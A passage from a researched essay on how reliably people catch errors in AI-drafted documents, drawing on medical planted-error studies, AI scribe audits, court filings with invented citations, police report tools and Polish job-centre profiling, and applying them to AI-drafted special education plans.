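The experiments with IEP goals did not test whether teachers find the mistakes in a draft. Medical researchers have come closer by planting errors and measuring what share of them reviewers catch.

Doctors who answer patients' messages with AI drafts, like teachers who edit AI-drafted plans, are short of time, know their field, and approve text that other people will act on.

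### Twenty doctors and four flawed replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it. On average they missed 66.6% of the flawed replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flawed reply, and only one corrected all four.

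Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One reply had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth answered a message about a sick child with general advice on stomach viruses, although the child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only five physicians caught this last error.

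For each flawed reply, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the draft unchanged, but at least 13 missed the error. This means at least four physicians edited each flawed reply without correcting the error. A clinic that checked only whether doctors edited their drafts would have counted them as active reviewers.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Only 70% agreed that they were accurate, so at least four physicians considered the drafts trustworthy but did not agree that they were accurate.

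This was a small experiment in one hospital system. Even if all 80 decisions (20 physicians each reviewing four flawed replies) were independent, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 44%. Four errors are too few to show which kinds of error physicians tend to miss.

Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without them. A tired doctor writing without a draft might also have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. Doctors at work can also ignore the drafts. Staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Even so, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the belief that a qualified professional who reads a draft will usually notice a serious mistake.

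### Why other experiments find higher catch rates

Published figures for the share of errors people detect in medical text range from about 25% to 92%, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Much of that range comes from differences in the task.

Radiologists catch most errors when they proofread reports. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Gertz and colleagues, who seeded 200 reports with common errors such as omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, while less senior specialists and doctors still in training caught 80.0%. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report.

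More experienced radiologists caught more errors in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Twelve radiologists, in two groups, searched 100 Chinese emergency reports containing 64 planted errors. Residents, the doctors in training, caught 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, while their more experienced colleagues caught from 68.8% to 93.8%.

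A careful reader can catch some errors in a radiology report from the report alone. The radiologist describes the findings and then gives an impression, so if the findings mention the left finger and the impression mentions the right, one of them is wrong. Some errors in a special education plan can be caught the same way. If the present levels section listed a need for 90 minutes of reading instruction and the services section provided 60, the student's teacher could notice the conflict without opening another document. In the draft for the invented seventh-grader, however, the 60 minutes conflicts only with the evaluation, which is a separate document.

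The radiologists were also looking for errors, while Biro's physicians were answering patients. Half of the reports in Shen and colleagues' test contained at least one error. The researchers had planted the errors in ordinary hospital reports, so the radiologists did not have to resist an AI system's suggestions. The radiology studies therefore measure proofreading under good conditions. Even then the results vary, and Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study of head scan reports in which human readers caught only 33% to 69% of factual errors.

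Directed review can also avoid false alarms. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading when a report had one or two planted errors, 2.7 when it had three or four, and 4.2 when it had five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged three errors in total. Some logged errors may not be the planted ones, so these counts can't be read as catch rates. But they suggest that people can look carefully for errors without "correcting" much that was already right, a risk that Lijo's formula for checking time leaves out.

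### Looking for what is missing

Reviewers can miss many omissions even when they have the source record. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to compare AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the full source text and highlight important content the summaries left out. Unaided, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each review. With a tool that flagged likely omissions, they found 60.3% themselves, a rise that could be due to chance.

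These clinicians had the source, were looking for omissions and took their time, yet they missed about half. The figure is less certain than it looks because another AI model, GPT-5, produced the list of omissions. When two clinicians labeled a sample of documents, they agreed with GPT-5 only slightly less than with each other, but neither level of agreement was perfect. Reviewers may therefore have reasonably considered some of the "missed" omissions unimportant.

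GPT-5 also applied a strict standard for what a summary should include. It labeled 48.6% of the source sentences in the hospital records as important and missing from the summary, compared with 11.4% in the consultations. The hospital figure amounts to more than 50 sentences in a record of average length, and a doctor would be unlikely to want all of them back in a short summary. No clinician scored the edited summaries, so the study measured only what the clinicians noticed.

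For the seventh-grader, the missing speech-to-text software is a single recommendation in an evaluation that may run to many pages. His teacher therefore has a shorter search than the clinicians did, because she only needs to find the recommendations and check each against the draft. Overlooking one sentence would also do more harm.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The most familiar explanation for why reviewers miss errors is that fluent text lowers suspicion. Clumsy writing may make a reader wonder what else is wrong, and AI drafts are rarely clumsy. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and medical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls this effect untested. To isolate it, researchers would have to put the same errors into polished and clumsy drafts and compare how often reviewers catch them.

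Biro's results give one reason for doubt. At least 13 of the 20 physicians also missed the misspelled medication, a surface error that ought to stand out in good prose.

Researchers have more directly tested anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls a person's judgment toward it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a suggested rating that appeared to come from AI. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, as Sánchez recounts. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

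Rating an image is more like choosing service minutes than proofreading present levels, because in both cases a person has to settle on a category or number that the evidence doesn't dictate. The experiment therefore supports the worry that the number in a draft can influence the one a team chooses, but it doesn't show how large that influence would be for a team discussing a child it knows.

In a smaller study, experience protected readers better against the AI's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced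 ones.

The experts in the two studies may have differed by chance, since so few took part. The tasks also differed, because a reader who sees a marked spot on a scan can examine it and decide it is a normal blood vessel, while a suggested rating doesn't direct the reader to anything specific. If that explains the contrast, teachers should find it easier to reject a specific false claim, such as the student's supposed sensitivity to noise, than to avoid being influenced by a suggested number.

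Medical studies support Green's point that warnings and training don't reliably prevent automation bias. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also describes chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had received AI training. They might have done worse without the training, so the trial is no reason to abandon it.

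### Whether omissions are harder to catch

The experiments give only mixed support to the idea that omissions are harder to catch than false statements.

In Shen and colleagues' comparison, residents caught 25% and 50% of the critical omissions but slightly more than half of all errors. Some omissions were single words, such as the "no" in "no fracture", and others were findings that the radiologist had described but left out of the impression. A reader could detect both kinds from the report alone. When a special education plan omits an accommodation that appears only in the child's evaluation, the omission is probably easier to miss, because nothing else in the plan depends on it.

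Biro's physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same low rate. Fox and colleagues, who point this out, suggest that the large gap between the two is mainly a weakness of AI models that check medical notes. They build such checking tools commercially, though this comparison doesn't favor their products. The comparison is also based on four replies, and the physicians missed most errors of both kinds, which left little room for them to do worse on omissions.

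AI tools may produce more omissions than false statements, so omissions would matter even if people caught both equally often. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft a note for the clinician to sign. Omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors. If an IEP tool had a similar pattern, a teacher who corrected every false statement could still leave most of the errors in the plan. But an IEP tool starts from whatever the teacher uploads, not from a recorded conversation, so its mix of errors could be quite different.

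### When reviewers make less effort

People may also look less carefully because they expect the tool to have done the work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment in which AI support cut the time two radiologists took to read a mammogram from 21 seconds to 13. The share of cancers they flagged (sensitivity) fell by 7%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared (specificity) rose by 28%.

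Reviewers can sometimes put in less effort without getting worse results. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, AI support reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, according to Sánchez. Specificity was 98.5% with and without AI. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which makes it less likely that the quicker process missed more cancers.

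The Swedish result is some of the best evidence that people and AI can work well together, but the AI in that study examined the same mammogram as the radiologist and helped to find cancers. An IEP drafting tool writes the text that the teacher must then check, and it may never have had access to her source record. The teacher has good reason to save effort if the tool has found something in the evaluation, but not if the draft merely reads well, because fluent writing doesn't show that the plan is right.

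### Rare errors

Reviewers may be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues' explanation, quoted in Medical Economics, is that people grow more complacent as automation becomes more reliable. The 14 sound replies may therefore have made the physicians less watchful for the four flawed ones, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't vary the share of flawed replies.

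The reading-time experiment used a set of mammograms with far more cancers than ordinary screening would include. Radiologists who read this set without AI flagged a much larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, but they also cleared fewer of the healthy women. This is what one would expect if people need less evidence to raise an alarm when they think cancer is common. Similarly, a teacher might question an odd accommodation in a plan drafted by a tool she distrusts but accept the same accommodation from a tool that has been right for months.

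The two settings also differed in ways other than how rare cancer was. The radiologists in the experiment could not see a woman's earlier mammograms, and their false alarms did not send healthy women for more tests. The comparison therefore supports the rare-error effect but does not show how strong it is.

Planted-error studies may exaggerate catch rates for the same reason. Shen and colleagues planted 64 errors in the 100 reports they gave radiologists. Their AI checker found 117 true errors in 800 real reports, or about 15 per 100. The checker will have missed some, but the radiologists in the experiment probably met errors much more often than they would at work. A school that tested its teachers by planting four errors in every draft might also overestimate how many errors they normally catch.

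### What happens as AI drafts improve

Better models should make fewer errors, but teachers may then catch a smaller share of them. The finished plans will improve only if the drop in errors outweighs the drop in the share that teachers catch.

Suppose today's drafts contain four errors on average and a teacher catches half, so two reach the final plan. A new model makes only three errors per draft, but she has come to trust it and catches just 20%, so 2.4 errors reach the plan, slightly more than before. If the next model makes one error per draft, the final plans will have fewer errors than today's even if she catches none.

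In general, if a new model's drafts contain fewer errors than the finished plans used to, the average plan can't get worse, even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of the errors. Smaller improvements are riskier because they can make the reviewer less careful, and she may then miss more additional errors than the better drafts avoid.

Such a change could do more harm where reviewers are good than where they are poor. If a teacher caught 80% of the errors, a new model would have to make 80% fewer to guarantee that her plans got no worse. If she caught only a third, as Biro's physicians did, a model that made a third fewer would be enough. Poor review is therefore a reason to improve drafting tools as well as a reason not to rely on the reviewer.

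Even if plans contain fewer errors on average, some children's plans can contain more. The new model might make one error in a typical draft but still make four for a student whose evaluation nobody uploaded. If his teacher used to catch half of the errors and now catches 20%, an average of 3.2 reach his plan instead of two. The errors that remain in better drafts may also be the hardest for people to find, because developers can more easily remove mistakes that users notice and report.

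People working with a good model don't always get good results either. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, physicians working through difficult diagnoses scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians were using it for advice, not correcting its drafts, but the result suggests that people can fail to benefit from good output as well as miss bad output. A teacher who rightly trusts her own knowledge of a child could still delete a useful accommodation that the child's evaluation recommends.

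### From doctors to teachers

A doctor's catch rate can't be applied directly to special education. The table below shows how much would depend on the teacher's rate. The third column gives the chance that she corrects all four faults in the seventh-grader's draft, assuming she is equally likely to catch each one and catching one doesn't affect her chance of catching the others. The last column gives how many errors an AI draft would need to have to end up, after her review, no better than a plan she wrote herself with two errors.

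| Catch rate | Where researchers found a similar rate | Chance of correcting all four faults | Errors in the AI draft at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Biro's physicians | 1% | 3 |
| 50% | Bedi and colleagues, unaided clinicians | 6% | 4 |
| 80% | Gertz's less senior radiologists | 41% | 10 |

If she caught 80% of the faults, she would still usually leave at least one in the draft, but AI drafting would be worthwhile even if the drafts were fairly poor. At 33%, the drafts would need to be nearly as accurate as her own work to be worth using.

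Teachers have one large advantage over the physicians, whose patients were invented. The seventh-grader's teacher knows him, so she might recognize from memory that the claim about noise is false and that the speech-to-text software is missing. She is less likely to remember whether his evaluation supported 60 or 90 minutes, especially if she has 35 students.

A teacher might also notice a false statement and leave it in. The radiologists in *RadMatch* judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter. A teacher could likewise decide that a false sentence about noise is harmless, without considering that her team might later base a goal on it.

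Teachers can usually spend longer on a plan than doctors spend on a message, but an IEP and the scattered records behind it also take much longer to read. The clinicians in Bedi's study took about 11 minutes with sources that averaged 52 sentences for consultations and 115 for hospital stays. At that pace, comparing a draft with 500 sentences of evaluations and notes would take between 50 minutes and nearly two hours. Teachers in Mesquite report spending about 45 minutes preparing an entire plan.

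The teacher's experience should matter too. Inexperienced reviewers did worst in the mammogram, brain scan and emergency report experiments, though the margin varied. That is a reason to be cautious about relying on novice teachers as reviewers, even if ChatGPT helps them write better goals.

A planted-error study with IEPs would need only simple equipment. Researchers could give special education teachers a student's evaluation, classroom data and meeting notes, plus a full AI draft containing errors like those in the seventh-grader's draft. A second group would write the plan from the same records without AI. Counting the errors in both groups' finished plans would provide the comparison that Biro's experiment lacked, and varying the number of planted errors would show whether teachers, too, miss more when errors are rare. Teachers working from invented records could not draw on months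 spent with the child, so the study would probably understate how often they catch false claims about their own students. It would more fairly test whether they catch errors in service minutes, which they would have to look up for a real student too.

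## Whether reviewers catch errors in daily work

Nobody plants errors in daily work, so researchers have to rely on the records it leaves, which measure different things. Suppose the teacher of the invented seventh-grader rewrites half of the draft of his plan, deletes the false claim about noise, and signs a version that still has the other three errors. An audit of the draft would find the tool's four errors, and a log of her edits would show how much she changed. Only a comparison of the signed plan with his records would show that she had missed three of the four errors.

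Reports from the field often treat the error rate in drafts or the amount of editing as a measure of how well review works, but neither shows whether reviewers catch the errors.

### Errors in the drafts of AI scribes

Medicine has the most detailed counts of errors in drafts. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Of the 565 notes produced, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified failure. The share falls to 24.8% after excluding invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided.

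Many of the failures would look ordinary to a reader because, like the 60 minutes in the seventh-grader's draft, they were believable entries in the right part of the form. One note gave half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had specified. Another listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen the patient took for cramps. Two of the products described physical examinations after telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

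All 565 notes were drafts that no clinician had reviewed, and Fox and colleagues state that they did not measure what a signing clinician would have caught. The consultations used actors, simulated encounters or scripts that the researchers wrote, not real patients. The share of notes with a failure ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% depending on the source.

The error count also depends heavily on who judges the errors. AI models first proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements, which left 618. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 of these in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 she saw.

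Fox and colleagues then had one of the models recheck the candidate errors from 115 of the notes under a more lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with a failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The lenient instruction is closer to what most people mean by proofreading. Both clinicians seemed to favor the lenient standard too, since they judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors.

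The researchers work for the evaluation company Composo, so they have a commercial interest in finding that scribes need evaluating. They did not use their own products in the count, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. But they withheld the notes and the names of the scribes, so nobody else can fully recheck the figures for each product.

The census did not compare AI notes with notes that clinicians wrote themselves. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison, by Palm and colleagues, which reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. If those figures are roughly right, the AI drafts were worse, but many of the notes they replaced had errors too.

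Regulators nevertheless rely on human review, which the census leaves out. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues point out that this classification depends on the clinician's review.

### What clinicians change

Clinicians correct facts as well as wording in AI-drafted clinical notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with finished text in 200 real notes from the University of California, Irvine. It sorted the changes into 713 units, each of which could fall into several categories. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3% and medications in 27.3%. Style changes were much less common.

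This is good evidence that reviewers do more than polish the prose. But the researchers selected notes that clinicians had edited and did not look for errors the clinicians had left uncorrected. If a doctor corrected one wrong dose and missed another, the data would show only the correction.

Some clinicians sign AI-drafted notes without changing anything. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Among the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched.

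Those untouched notes may have needed no correction. Under the strict standard in the census, about two-thirds of drafts had no verified failure, so a careful physician could have left one note in seven unedited. But almost every draft needed a correction under the lenient standard, which would mean that physicians missed errors in most of the untouched notes. We can't tell from the editing data which is true.

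Surveying clinicians doesn't settle whether reviewers catch errors either, because clinicians can only report the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who used scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of their documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documentation, and 16% said they corrected 10% or less. The doctors who correct little may have better drafts, or they may be overlooking more errors.

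Some evidence suggests that reviewers miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians caught at most about a quarter of the flawed notes. The automated reviewer probably made some mistakes, so the true share could be higher.

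### What remains after the signature

To find out whether review fails, researchers must follow the same document from draft to signature and check both versions against the source record. The clearest such study predates today's language models. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) examined 217 documents dictated by physicians. Software transcribed the speech, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it.

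| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Documents with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition draft | 7.4 | 96.3% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 58.1% |
| After the physician signed | 0.3 | 42.4% |

*For the record*, a review of research on voice tools in healthcare, reports that human review of speech-recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, and concludes that this review makes a meaningful difference. Even so, more than four in ten signed documents still contained an error of some kind.

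However, most of the improvement in Zhou's study came from the transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct the text. The physicians' review then reduced the share of documents with an error by about a quarter, from 58.1% to 42.4%. Their review is the step most like a teacher checking an AI draft before signing it, although teachers usually have no transcriptionist to correct the draft first.

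The drafts also contained different kinds of errors. Speech-recognition software tends to mistranscribe words, which often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, whereas a language model's errors usually read well. Teachers might therefore remove a smaller share of the errors in an IEP draft than these figures suggest.

No equally complete study of AI scribes seems to exist. In their August 2026 letter, *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) ask for research that follows errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note to later referrals, orders and summaries. They worry that a mistake in a signed note becomes source material for the next one. The same could happen in a school if the false claim about noise stays in the seventh-grader's plan. Next year's teacher may upload that plan as part of the student's source record, and the next AI draft would then repeat the claim with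 a document to support it.

### Message drafts that clinicians ignore

In Biro and colleagues' experiment, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed draft replies to patients' messages unchanged. This seems to contradict what happens in real clinics, where physicians ignore most drafts.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes several pilots in working clinics. English and colleagues found that staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts, and Garcia and colleagues found average use of 20%. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, use was 17.5%, rising to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses. Clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also describes low use and a nearly universal need for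 edits in the live pilots.

Both findings can be true because a clinician in a real clinic can see at a glance that a draft misses the point and write her own reply instead. The drafts she keeps are likely to be the better ones, but she may still check them poorly.

For example, suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 draft replies to patients and 200 contain an error. If clinicians used every draft and missed two-thirds of the errors, about 133 flawed replies would reach patients. If they used only the 200 drafts that looked best, and 20 of those had errors, about 13 flawed replies would reach patients, even though the clinicians were no better at finding errors.

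Low use of the drafts therefore protects patients but is weak evidence of how well clinicians review them. The 2.6% is also less reassuring than it looks, because if it and the 17.5% are both shares of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used with little or no change.

Teachers probably get less of this protection. The tools in these pilots drafted replies in clinicians' inboxes whether or not the clinicians wanted them. A teacher who opens ChatGPT and types in a student's details already wants a draft, and without one she would spend hours writing the plan herself. Her situation is closer to that of the physicians in the experiment.

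The drafts didn't reliably save time either. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or answering messages, although clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion improved. In a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians with AI drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply, and sent longer messages. Some kept the draft's pleasantries but rewrote the substance.

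### The Dartmouth analysis

A widely reported study from Dartmouth College estimates how much editing AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages would need. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes it as an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations. That figure is accurate, but it counts conversations, not drafts that doctors corrected.

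In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and drew their test sets from the other 2,000. They had AI models answer the test messages and compared each answer with a reply a clinician had written independently, but they did not watch anyone edit a draft.

Their score combines two shares. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained, so a low figure means she would have to add a lot. Precision is the share of the draft that matched her reply, so a low figure means she would have to delete a lot. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

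*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays low if either recall or precision is low, so a model can't score well by writing a long draft that mentions everything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the commercial models, with a recall of 43% and a precision of 20%. Its average score was 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. The test used 100 partly synthetic messages.

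One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another clinician, scored 0.24, close to the model's 26% reduction. By this measure, a good model was about as useful as a qualified colleague. Clinicians write different replies, so much of what they change in a draft may be a matter of preference.

The amount of editing is an unreliable measure of review. A teacher who changes 60% of a plan may have removed many errors or just preferred her own wording. Reviewers of the edit log can't tell which without checking the changes against the child's records.

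The analysis did find one safety gap. Without special training or prompting, three small models asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Patient Care Online gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication who wrote that she had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A clinician who checked only whether the advice was accurate might not have noticed the missing question.

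### Court filings with invented cases

Court filings provide direct evidence that errors remain in documents people have signed. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. Lawyers have still filed many briefs citing cases that an AI tool invented.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It contained more than 700 cases by December 2025 and was growing by several a day. Many involve people who represented themselves, so not all are failures by professionals.

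In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had written the first draft himself, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and run the result through other AI tools to check for errors. He did not read the final text before filing it.

He wrote the original text himself, like a teacher who has ChatGPT reword her own notes, but that helps only if the author reads the reworded version. The opposing lawyers had not reported the fabrications either, so the court refused to award them their fees.

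The database proves that professionals with a legal duty to check sometimes don't. It can't show how often, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Seven hundred failures would be 7% of 10,000 such filings but 0.007% of 10 million. The count also leaves out invented cases that no judge noticed. It will grow if more lawyers use AI or if judges look harder, even if lawyers check just as carefully.

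Invented cases are also unusually easy to catch, because a judge or an opponent can look up the citation in minutes. A misleading summary of a real case is harder to catch, so even in court, the errors people find are probably not typical of the ones they miss.

### Police reports

Police reports are closer to special education plans, since one person usually writes them, under time pressure, about events few others saw. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The officer then edits and signs it.

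Draft One leaves bracketed gaps for the officer to fill in and requires the officer to confirm that the report is accurate. Police departments can also turn on a feature that inserts obvious errors for the officer to remove. These safeguards make it harder to submit a report unread, but an officer could fill every gap and delete every inserted error without replaying the footage to check the rest of the report.

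Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing AI report software when it produced a draft saying that an officer had turned into a frog. The camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. The story spread widely as an example of AI failure, but the police caught the error while the report was still a draft. A draft that attributed one man's words to another would be much more dangerous and much less likely to make the news.

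For a long time, outsiders could not tell how much officers changed the AI's drafts. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original draft. The logs recorded that an officer had used the tool but not which words the AI had written. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. Without the original drafts, nobody could later work out whether a false statement came from the officer or the software.

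Adams and colleagues tested the promised time savings in a randomized trial with 85 officers at a police department in New Hampshire. Across 755 reports, AI assistance did not significantly change how long officers took. They may have spent the time they saved on checking, or the tool may have saved little. The trial did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the reports got better or worse.

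State laws have begun to fill the gap in the records. Utah requires police officers who write a report with AI to disclose this in the report and certify that they have checked it. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 1, 2026, also requires departments to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on.

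California's rule could eventually let researchers measure the share of errors that officers catch. They could check the first draft against the footage, list its errors, and see which ones the officer corrected in the signed report. Comparing the two documents without the footage would show only what the officer changed. To measure this for IEPs, a school district would need to keep the AI draft, the signed IEP and everything the teacher gave the tool.

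### Override rates and the Polish unemployed

Government agencies sometimes defend their oversight by saying that staff can override the software, but staff may rarely do so. In 2014, Poland's job centers began using a computer score based on an interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could receive. Staff could change a person's profile, but according to official figures they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

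Critics took this as proof that staff approved scores without properly reviewing them. Reports on the system also described clerks who lacked the time to question a score or feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government ended the profiling in 2019.

The critics were probably right about Poland, but the low override rate doesn't prove it. If staff override only wrong results, the override rate is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. A rate of 0.58% could mean that the tool was wrong in 0.58% of cases and staff caught every error. It could also mean that the tool was wrong in 20% of cases and staff caught 2.9% of the errors, which would leave more than 19% of people with the wrong profile.

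A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because staff may override correct results. To interpret a high or low rate, someone has to sample cases, including those the staff left alone, and decide independently what the right result would have been.

The Polish evidence about working conditions is more useful than the rate. A teacher who is allowed to change any line of a draft may still leave the draft unchanged if she has four plans due on Friday, or if increasing a student's service minutes would mean explaining the cost to her principal.

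### Special education plans

There seems to be no public record of an AI drafting error that remained in an IEP after the plan took effect. The false claim about "Steve" never got past Ranis's draft, the Georgetown tests used imaginary students, and another boy's name got into a real plan through copying and pasting, not AI.

This lack of cases is weak evidence that teachers catch the errors. More than half of the special education teachers in CDT's survey said they used AI for IEPs or 504 plans, so errors could have survived in many signed plans. For a case to become known, somebody would have to notice that the plan was wrong, trace the mistake to an AI draft that the teacher may not have kept, and make it public despite the privacy of student records.

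When a legal filing cites an invented court case, the opposing lawyer and the judge can both look it up. The seventh-grader's evaluation is in a confidential file, and unless someone opens it again, it will look as if his team chose 60 minutes.

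## Whether parents, meetings and hearings catch what the teacher misses

After a teacher finishes with an AI draft, the IEP team discusses it, the parents read it, and the team returns to it a year later. Parents who are unhappy with it can complain to the state or ask for a hearing. Supporters of AI drafting could reasonably say that these later reviews make a teacher's mistakes matter less, provided the reviewers look at something besides the draft.

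### The team meeting

Five or six people might discuss the invented seventh-grader's draft. His science teacher could point out that noise has never bothered him, and the psychologist who evaluated him would probably remember recommending speech-to-text. Their knowledge makes the meeting a valuable second review. But the psychologist may not be there, because IDEA requires only that someone on the team be able to interpret the evaluation. If nobody present has read it recently, the team could discuss the draft's 60 minutes at length without learning that the evaluation supports 90.

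Team members may not know what is in the plan. *State Complaint No. 025-006 Letter of Decision* (2025), from Washington, D.C.'s state-level education agency (OSSE), describes a student whose plan had required teachers to email the parent every week. A school employee told investigators that the plan contained no such accommodation, and staff notes wrongly listed a note-taking app as part of the plan.

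The plan's present levels section also contained another student's name, although the data were accurate. The team agreed to correct the name, but the signature software sent the amended plan to school staff before the parent. Some staff had not signed, so the parent still had no copy when OSSE issued its decision. OSSE ordered the school system to send the parent the amendment and a written notice, train staff, and hold a meeting to review the student's services and accommodations. Nothing in the decision suggests anyone used AI.

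### What parents can see

The seventh-grader's parents would probably object to the claim about noise. They are much less likely to notice that speech-to-text is missing, because they would have to remember one recommendation from a long evaluation. Many parents also don't know how much reading instruction is usual for a child with dyslexia, so 60 minutes might sound generous.

Parents need time to read the draft. Washington, D.C., requires schools to give parents the documents for a meeting at least five business days ahead, or 24 hours ahead if the school arranges the meeting on shorter notice. IDEA sets no such deadline for sharing a draft. In a 2018 case, a Wisconsin parent wanted nothing changed until an independent evaluator had assessed the child. The district sent the finished plan without scheduling another meeting, and the state's Department of Public Instruction found that it had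 not given the parent enough time to take part meaningfully.

Copied text can also make a plan hard for parents to check. Parent Advocacy Portal's *Oakland Unified's Defective 2018 IEP Denied Parents Meaningful Participation*, an unofficial summary of a California hearing decision, describes a plan in which the district copied the present levels almost word for word from the previous year's plan. The parents could not easily separate old information from new, and their draft had no page listing the services. The judge found that these faults undermined the parents' ability to understand the offer. An AI tool given last year's plan could mix old and new facts in the same way but reword them, so parents could not recognize the old facts by their repeated wording.

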